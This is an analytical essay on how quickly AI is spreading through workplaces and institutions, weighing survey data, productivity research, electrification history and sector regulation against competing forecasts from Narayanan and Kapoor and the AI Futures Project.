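Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This shows why products should be tested where people will use them, but it is weak evidence about today's models because the tool belongs to an older kind of AI. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors have bypassed such systems by typing a treatment plan into a chatbot and asking what they have missed. That is a real use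 of AI in medicine, but the chatbot only assists a doctor who consults it. A sepsis alarm has to monitor every patient without being asked, and a doctor may not be there to notice when it misses a case.

The predictive-optimisation case covers about 50 applications of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still use simple statistical formulas that are decades old. Newer machine-learning methods are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers find it hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. The AI Futures Project calls these applications a relic of the debates of the 2010s. Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that some events are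 too random for anyone to predict well also suggests a simpler explanation. If that is true of what a defendant will do over the next two years, the old formulas may survive because better models are only slightly more accurate.

Self-driving cars are their best case. Developers improved the cars in much the same way as AlphaZero improved at chess: better software let a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero went round this loop in hours. Cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. In 2025, Second Thoughts could still write that the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, were not available on freeways or in snow. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three American regions that November, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week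 in six metropolitan areas. The product is now real and growing quickly, but it has spread one city and one type of road at a time, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account would lead one to expect. (Vehicle licensing has also shaped where it can operate.)

### Would better learners need fewer miles?

The AI Futures Project accepts this history but explains it differently. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group therefore attributes the slow progress to AI's poor data efficiency, meaning that AI learns less from each example than a person does, rather than to the road itself. Developers can improve data efficiency, and the group sees no reason why improvement should stop at the human level. It extends the argument to knowledge of society, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can advance only through slow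 experiments on people and organisations. The group suggests that a good enough learner might extract a lot from the hundreds of millions of conversations that ChatGPT has every day.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, told OpenAI that the model had become more efficient at learning how to explore and solve unfamiliar environments. The data-efficiency reply is therefore stronger than when the group made it in 2025, at least for settings where a failed attempt does no harm.

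Data efficiency helps with some of the three cases more than others. A sepsis tool that could adjust to a new hospital after a few dozen patients might have avoided much of Epic's trouble, though staff would still have had to check that the adjustment worked. Data efficiency would do little to improve predictions about defendants if the outcomes depend mostly on chance.

Comparing self-driving cars with teenage drivers conflates learning to drive with showing that one drives safely. Teenagers start with sixteen years of experience of seeing and moving, and AI models may come to have an equivalent from their general training. But new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. People tolerate that partly because each teenager drives one car, whereas a fault in a robotaxi company's software may be in every car it runs.

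Showing that a self-driving car rarely fails takes a lot of driving, however fast it learned to drive. As a rule of thumb, a developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that something happens less than once in *n* miles needs about 3*n* miles in which it never happens. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a robotaxi fleet would need some 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Minor crashes are more common and give earlier evidence, and simulations can rule out many faults before a car is driven in public. A company could also collect the miles much faster by using more cars, but this would expose more people to cars it had not yet shown to be safe.

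## How fast people and firms are taking up AI

AI companies can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day they release it, which nobody could do with electricity or the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor think this helps explain why AI seems to be arriving so fast. In the 1990s, they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, people heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper and often tried it at work or at a friend's house before paying for a connection. Now people have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it. They usually decide not to, but having to keep deciding makes adoption feel much faster than it is.

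Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Four things often get mixed up in arguments about the speed of uptake: whether people have access to AI, whether they ever use it, how much of their time they spend with it, and whether it changes how much they produce. The gaps between them can be wide. In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), a survey by a company that trains staff to use AI, 69 per cent of workers said their employer was promoting AI agents in some way, for example by providing the tools, but only 16 per cent used the agent tools they had.

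### The adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped logistic curve. If *s* is the share of people who use the technology and *k* is the growth rate, the share rises each year by roughly *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest when half of people have adopted the technology, and slow again when only reluctant people remain.

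On this curve the odds of being a user, *s*/(1 − *s*), grow at the constant rate *k*. Going from 10 per cent of people (odds of 1 to 9) to 90 per cent (9 to 1) multiplies the odds by 81, which takes ln 81 ÷ *k*, or 4.39 ÷ *k*, years. At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, that is about 15 years. The earlier rise from 1 to 10 per cent takes eight years, and the share of users never grows by more than about 7.5 percentage points a year. At a growth rate of 1, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4 years.

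### The 2024 survey that both sides cite

The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same American survey. In August 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39 per cent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The sample was just over 5,000 people, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. Among workers, 28 per cent used generative AI for their jobs, 24 per cent had done so in the previous week, and about one in nine used it every working day.

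The economists estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is between 12 and 84 minutes for the average worker, including the majority who spent no time on it. To estimate the effect on output, they assumed that AI makes people 25 per cent more productive while they are using it, the median result of five randomised studies, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. Multiplying the share of hours by this gain gives a one-off rise in output per hour of between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, not an addition to growth every year. The economists called the estimate "highly speculative", CFO Dive reported.

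Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the small share of hours than to the figure of 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project objects that time spent is a poor guide to importance. Its examples are that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a White House aide could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. The group also expects the hours to rise quickly, and later rounds of the survey can show whether they do.

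### The same survey in 2026

The survey has continued every quarter. It asks employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and it asks everyone else whether they use it. The current version of the data, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, puts adoption at 44.6 per cent in August 2024, higher than first published, and at 61.8 per cent in May 2026. The share of work hours that were AI-assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent over about the same period, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

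Uptake fell in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Overall use and time saved declined slightly, while the share of people using AI at work fell by almost five percentage points, back to its November 2025 level. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would not usually produce a fall that large. Some of the decline may be seasonal, since time saved also dipped in the summer of 2025.

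Fitting the logistic curve to the start and end of each series gives a rough idea of speed.

| US survey measure | Late 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 | Years from 10% to 90%, at the pace up to May | The same, at the pace up to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% | 40.5% | 15 | 27 |
| Work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 15 to 17 | 29 to 33 |

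The starting figures for adults and workers are from August 2024. Up to May, use at work was growing at almost exactly 0.3 a year, the rate in the worked example. A single weak quarter nearly doubles the estimate, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The curve also assumes that everyone eventually adopts AI. If use levels off at, say, 70 per cent of adults, the country is approaching that ceiling faster than the table suggests.

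The survey also asks recent users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. This measure, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rose from 1.4 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 per cent in May 2026. The latest figure is already more than double the top of the 2024 range for productivity, but the two are not equivalent, because users are guessing how long the work would have taken and may not spend the saved time working. The savings are also uneven. In November 2024, a third of daily users reported saving at least four hours a week, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), while official productivity statistics showed no marked effect.

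### What firms report

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its estimate of how many use AI depends heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", so a business that used a chatbot for its marketing or accounts could now answer yes. The share jumped to around 18 per cent.

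The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in November 2025, estimated from answers to the old question that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent. Under the new question, use has grown steadily, from 17.3 per cent of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data. The logistic growth rate is about 0.5 a year under both wordings. At that rate, the share of firms using AI would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in roughly nine years.

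A change in wording may cause another break in the series. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order. In the last data collected with the old term, 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

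*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms and 41 per cent of workers used AI at the end of 2025. Some workers surely use chatbots without their employers' knowledge, but the firm figure is also lower because the survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. In a 2018 survey described in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI, but the figure was 18 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

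Firms that have adopted AI mostly see little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI use was much higher among their firms, at 69 per cent, than in the Census data. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

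### Who uses it, and for what

Uptake outside America looks broadly similar. According to OECD figures reported by CX Network, about 41 per cent of employed people used generative AI, compared with three-quarters of students and one in eight retired or otherwise inactive people. Between 2024 and 2025, use grew at the fastest rate among people aged 55 to 74, who started from a low level.

The most detailed evidence on work is again American. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation AI regularly helped with. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". At least one worker in five uses AI in more than four-fifths of occupations, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the workers who do them. People with the same duties often differ in their use of AI, and age,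 sex and education explain little of the difference. Experience explains more, because workers who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning takes time, but it also suggests that use will deepen even if the models don't improve.

AI companies can observe what people actually do with AI, but only among their own customers. OpenAI's June 2026 report on its Codex agent found that people other than software developers were the fastest-growing group of users. It drew on a 0.1 per cent sample of individual users who had let the company train on their queries, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Chat logs also rarely show the user's occupation, and Bick and colleagues found that classifying chats by task tends to put too many into generic activities common to many occupations.

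### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading item in the debate. Social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT was free and useful from the start, and its early users were curious people responding to enormous publicity. About a year later its audience had apparently only doubled, to 200 million, a slowdown the chart doesn't show because it stops after two months.

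The criticism of the chart is sound, but the slowdown did not last. By late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which is hard to explain as short-lived curiosity. The chart cannot show whether anyone had changed how they worked, and two months would have been too little time for that anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more telling statistic about depth of use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people had heard of or could see a better tool and did not use it. But in August 2025 GPT-5 began to choose between fast and thinking modes automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. Much of the barrier was apparently having to pick the model from a menu, which a product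 update fixed in a day. Habits, contracts and staff training will be harder to change.

### Doctors, lawyers and officials

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters, because a hospital has to approve and install a sepsis alarm, while a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It adds that these figures will only rise.

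Narayanan and Kapoor counter with a survey by the American Medical Association. A majority of doctors said they used AI, but that included using software to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures and the 76 per cent must measure different behaviours or different populations. For example, a doctor who once asked ChatGPT about a drug interaction might count as a user in one survey and not in the other.

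The national surveys suggest that the group's other figures are also too high. The rise from 19 to 79 per cent in a year between the two legal surveys implies a logistic growth rate of about 2.8, roughly nine times the rate for American workers as a whole, so the surveys probably asked different questions or reached different people. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports that a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that 28 per cent used AI at least a few times a week and 13 per cent daily. For the group's figure for officials to be right, government staff would have had to use AI at nearly twice the rate of employees overall, months before that poll.

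Still, the group is right that many people take up AI without waiting for their institutions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the task study, compares actual use with predictions based on what AI could do in each job. Special education teachers use AI at a rate of 71 per cent, roughly twice the prediction, and people who research laws and precedents also exceed the prediction. Medical secretaries were predicted to reach 61 per cent but are at 17 per cent, and use for prescribing treatments is also well below the prediction. Workers find uses for AI unprompted when they can choose their own methods, but hold back when they handle sensitive records or a mistake would be serious, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

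### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project argues more broadly that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption, so the average hardly matters. Bold firms could beat cautious ones and force them to follow, or a few bold users could be so powerful that nobody else needs to follow. The project's scenario, *AI 2027*, relies mainly on the second possibility. Its key adopters are the AI laboratories themselves, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. The project points out that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than the scenario had imagined. Surveys of ordinary workers cannot refute an argument about three such small groups, but the contracts show only that the military has access to AI, and the project concedes that it does not know in detail what the military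 does with it.

The competitive version is easier to check, and there is little evidence for it so far. If nine in ten executives see no effect on productivity, few can have seen a rival gain an advantage from AI. AI use is growing faster in some occupations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* reports that the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9 per cent in spring 2025 to 10.1 per cent a year later, though the quarterly figures are volatile.

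### Comparisons with earlier technologies

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers on the usual measure, the share of people who use it. In 2024, Bick and colleagues put use at almost 40 per cent two years after the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for the internet after two years and for computers after three. According to the adoption tracker, AI has now reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive in the 1980s, and that people who bought one for work probably used it for more than a few minutes a day. They argue that AI may have spread more slowly than computers did if adoption is measured in hours of use.

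Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, considers the pattern unremarkable. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians in November, he draws on a century of sociology to describe adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. Hype prompts people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain. People trust their own experience over advertising, so they stop using products that disappoint them. The task survey's finding about experience fits this account well. But Vinsel describes the order in which people adopt a tool, and that process could take five years or fifty. Lambert does give a pace in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), calling the present the first half-decade of a 50-year diffusion, even though he thinks AI is, or soon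 will be, as fundamental as electricity to office work.

### The measure that would settle it

The share of work hours that involve AI is the existing measure that best separates the two views. It was 5.3 per cent in August 2026. By the end of 2030, it would reach about 17 per cent at a growth rate of 0.3 and about 80 per cent at a growth rate of 1. The difference could be clear by 2028.

Agents will make hours of AI use harder to interpret, however. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night would be counted as using AI for ten minutes. Output per hour worked is a better test, and researchers should calculate it from firms' sales and payroll records rather than executives' impressions. They would have to follow the same firms before and after they began using AI heavily, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were already more likely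 to adopt AI. The same records would show whether light users were losing customers to heavy users, which should be happening if the boldest adopters are setting the pace for other firms.

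## Why organisations take years to reorganise around a new technology

AI makes many individual tasks faster, but few of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen any effect on their firm's productivity. This is partly because people use AI lightly. Much of the rest of the gap comes from how work passes through an organisation. When one person finishes a task faster, the work may just wait longer for the next person.

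### The arithmetic of one faster step

Suppose that a share *p* of the time a process takes goes on work that AI can speed up, and that AI does this work *s* times faster. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. For example, an insurance claim might take ten days, four of which go on reading documents and drafting letters. If AI does those two jobs ten times faster, the four days shrink to 0.4 and the claim takes 6.4 days, which is about 1.56 times faster. Even if AI read and drafted instantly, the other six days of work would remain, so the claim could never be processed more than about 1.67 times faster.

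| Share of the process affected | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A tool that doubles the speed of 90 per cent of the work saves more time than one that does 40 per cent of it instantly. A firm may therefore gain more by finding further uses for the model it already has, or by removing steps from the work, than by waiting for a better model, but both involve changing other people's jobs.

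The formula describes how long one claim takes. The number of claims an office can finish in a day depends on its slowest step, so using AI to speed up a different step may not increase that number at all. If staff can approve only 60 payments a day, an office that uses AI to draft 600 letters a day still pays only 60 claims. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI repeatedly speeds up parts of a workflow that are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already captured most of the gains available in those parts. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can absorb the remaining gains, because each side produces more and its rivals then have more to answer. They offer this as an observation from many cases, without a systematic count. The arithmetic also leaves out new things a firm does with AI, which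 may turn out to be the larger benefit.

### How factories changed over to electricity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short article that looked to the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Faster, Please! recounts this in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Narayanan draws on the same history in a conversation that O'Reilly published.

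In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. Around 1900, steam still provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery.

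Next came the "group drive", which used several motors, each turning a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The large gains came only with the "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine. Once wires had replaced shafts, a factory no longer needed heavy walls to hold up the shafting. It could spread over a single storey, with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them, and managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the others. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year,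 and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry.

About forty years passed between Edison's first sales of power, in 1882, and the boom. Owners waited partly because it didn't pay to tear down a steam-powered factory that still worked, and partly because electricity was expensive. It became much cheaper only after about 1914, when regional utilities built large power stations and joined up their networks. The wait for cheap power has no real counterpart today, because AI companies can supply a new model to everyone at once.

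David and Wright also warn against crediting the boom to electricity alone. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new buildings. These changes partly explain why redesigning factories brought such large benefits.

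David thought offices might change more slowly than factories, even though they have no shafts or brick walls to replace. A factory building eventually wears out, and its owner then has to decide what to build next. Physical wear never forces a similar decision about how a firm collects and passes on information, so a filing procedure from 1995 can stay in use indefinitely if nobody objects strongly enough.

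### The productivity J-curve

A firm also has to spend money on reorganisation before it earns any from it. In a hypothetical firm, 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm takes five of them off production to clean up its data, train their colleagues and redesign the work. Output falls to 95 with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. The five have built something of value, but statisticians don't count it as output. Two years later they return to their old jobs, and with the new process the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent, but part of that gain is the return on the earlier, uncounted work.

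The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. They attribute the early dip largely to mismeasurement, because the statistics understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. The explanation is plausible, but people could also use it to excuse a technology that never raises productivity, since that would produce the same dip. Only a later upturn would distinguish the two cases.

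In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) examined AI use and performance among manufacturers. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions on AI to a compulsory 2021 survey of factories, which 68 per cent of those sampled answered. Managers reported which kinds of AI they had, such as machine vision, and whether they used AI in six functions, such as quality control and maintenance. About 23 per cent of plants used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared it with each plant's performance. They also tracked some 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, which let them compare each firm with its own past.

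Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity 1.33 per cent lower, after allowing for many other differences between plants. Because plants choose whether to adopt AI, the team also estimated the effect on those whose decision depended on having staff with the right expertise, and found a loss of about 44 per cent. McElheran and colleagues do not consider that figure typical, and digitally advanced plants may well profit early. The estimate is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size, because it is so large and applies to such a specific group.

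The losses were only partly a matter of bookkeeping. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. McElheran and colleagues suggest this can happen because a system has to try bad settings for a production line while it learns the best ones, and because a manager who doesn't trust it yet may keep a second line running as a backup. Older plants did worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from dropping management practices that had served them well. An earlier study describes a valuable practice of this kind at an American car factory, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix them for everyone at the same station. A plant that hands its monitoring to AI may let such a routine lapse without realising how it helped.

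The upturn did appear, at least among survivors, with early adopters later growing faster on average. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 2 per cent higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Factories that did not use AI but belonged to firms that did also seemed to benefit, so a loss at one plant may overstate the company's overall loss.

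McElheran and colleagues did not know what year each plant adopted AI, so they could not say how long the productivity dip lasts, which is the most important number for the slow-diffusion argument. Their evidence also predates ChatGPT and covers systems used for prediction and inspection, often wired into physical machinery. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions has far less to disrupt. McElheran's remark in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that AI "isn't plug-and-play" therefore applies better to the factories she studied than to every office.

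### An experiment with 515 start-ups

The best recent evidence on generative AI comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups around the world. All received access to leading models, credits to use them and technical training. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other companies had rebuilt their work, teams and business models around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

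The firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, mainly in strategy and product development. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others. Their demand for outside capital fell by 39.5 per cent, but their demand for labour did not change. One company set up a chain of AI steps to classify work, check compliance and price bids. It did this without hiring technical staff, and its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

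Both camps can use this result. Among firms with the same tools and training, those that knew where to apply them did much better, as one would expect if organisation is the bottleneck. But the remedy was a set of case studies, and it worked within weeks. If firms are held back mostly by not knowing what others have done, that knowledge could spread in a few years through consultants, trade magazines and staff who change jobs. However, start-ups can act on such knowledge most easily, because they have few routines to undo and few managers who stand to lose a department. Most of the extra revenue also went to the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical firm did.

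### Does AI need less reorganisation?

Factory owners had to rewire a building to get the most from electricity, but a language model can read the emails, forms and manuals that a firm already has, and an agent can work in the same software as the staff. Some uses of AI hardly disturb an organisation. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025, and the company briefly withdrew it. When it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions, and no one at X or among its users had to redesign a job for that.

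The drawback of fitting a new technology into an existing system, though, is that less changes. Mill owners in the 1890s could install electric motors most quickly by connecting them to the old system of shafts, but this also changed their mills the least. Using a chatbot to draft the same report for the same three approvals has much the same drawback.

This parallel fails if AI can take over nearly every step of a process. A motor could only turn a shaft, but an AI system that did 99 per cent of a process ten times faster would make the whole process about nine times faster, even if the organisation kept all its old procedures. The leading models of late 2026 fell well short of that on Epoch AI's own office work. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI to close the gap within years, and if it does, the history of factory layouts will be a poor guide to how quickly organisations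 benefit from AI.

AI might also help plan the reorganisation, since it can describe how work flows through a firm, write software to connect two old databases and prepare training for staff. The start-up experiment gives a reason to doubt how much this would help. Firms in the comparison group also had leading models and could have asked them where AI would be most useful, yet they found far fewer uses than firms that had seen examples. Later models may give better advice because they will have learned from such examples, but they will find it harder to settle which manager gives up a budget. AI companies seem to regard integration as work for people. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations.

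### New firms without old habits

A new company can skip the reorganisation. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others founded around the same time in the same industry. Among companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the AI firms were 25 per cent smaller and had a higher share of engineers. Their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15 per cent lower, and their hierarchies were half a level flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly as the rest. In a broader sample of tens of thousands of companies, AI firms were only 12 per cent smaller, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

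Once the researchers allowed for other factors, building AI into the product predicted a staff smaller by about ten employees, but using AI tools at work did not predict a smaller staff. One company in the study, FazeShift, has ten people and handles invoicing and collections for other businesses, which would normally take a much larger team. An established firm, such as a manufacturer, that doesn't want to redesign its accounts department may be able to buy the service from a company like FazeShift instead.

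These are correlations, and valuations made during a boom reflect investors' hopes. Lower headcount doesn't prove lower costs, either. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that AI start-ups are spending as much as ever or more, with payments for AI use replacing salaries. But new firms are clearly entering. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports about 7 per cent more active start-ups in the industries more exposed to generative AI after ChatGPT's launch. The manufacturing results fit this pattern, since young firms lost less from adopting AI, particularly start-ups trying to grow.

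How quickly this could change a whole industry depends on how much faster the newcomers grow. If they begin with 1 per cent of sales, they will reach half the market in about 17 and a half years if the ratio of their sales to those of the older firms rises by 30 per cent a year, and in under seven years if it doubles annually. The faster rate is plausible in software and business services, where a newcomer needs little equipment and can win customers from anywhere. A new hospital or airline needs buildings or aircraft, trained staff and a licence before it can serve anyone, so most of the change in those industries will have to come from existing organisations.

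## Licences, regulation and liability, sector by sector

A start-up can avoid an older firm's habits, but it needs the same licences. In fields where a mistake can kill a patient or lose a court case, the law determines which tasks AI may do alone. Even where the law permits it, whether anyone is willing to let AI work alone depends on liability. The four sectors below differ in who can approve the use of AI and who is liable for its mistakes.

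| Sector (United States) | Who must approve | Who pays for errors | Position in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for devices, states for the right to practise | Mostly doctors and hospitals | AI assists widely and works alone in a few narrow uses | Safety data from pilots, insurance cover, payment for AI-only work |
| Law | State courts and bar associations | The lawyer who signs | Lawyers may use AI, but software may not act as a lawyer | Looser practice rules, court procedures that curb escalation |
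| Road transport | States for operation, federal standards for vehicle design | Usually the company running the car, if nobody is driving | Driverless taxis in some states only | State votes, a federal law, safety records |
| Air traffic control | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs the system | The federal government | Human controllers, much of their equipment decades old | Steady funding, a change in who runs it |

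### Medicine: easy to assist, hard to replace

The FDA has been fairly quick to let AI into hospitals. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. About 96 per cent went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but need not show that patients do better. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

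A product that works without a doctor must meet a much higher standard. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will refuse any scan outside its competence, because a fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few products to have met this standard. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, needs two photographs of a set resolution, and must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor.

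Radiology is the longest-running test of these rules. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts, and the average radiologist earned $520,000. The law is only part of the reason for this demand. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so even instant AI readings would have made them at most 1.56 times as productive. The many radiologists who now work remotely probably spend a larger share of their time interpreting images.

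The division of labour between radiologists and AI had barely changed by late 2026. Nevada has nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, and clinics there use AI for administrative work while doctors keep the final say on diagnoses, according to FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026). A more ambitious product, Aidoc's First Read, drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the FDA gave it "breakthrough" status in June. That status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

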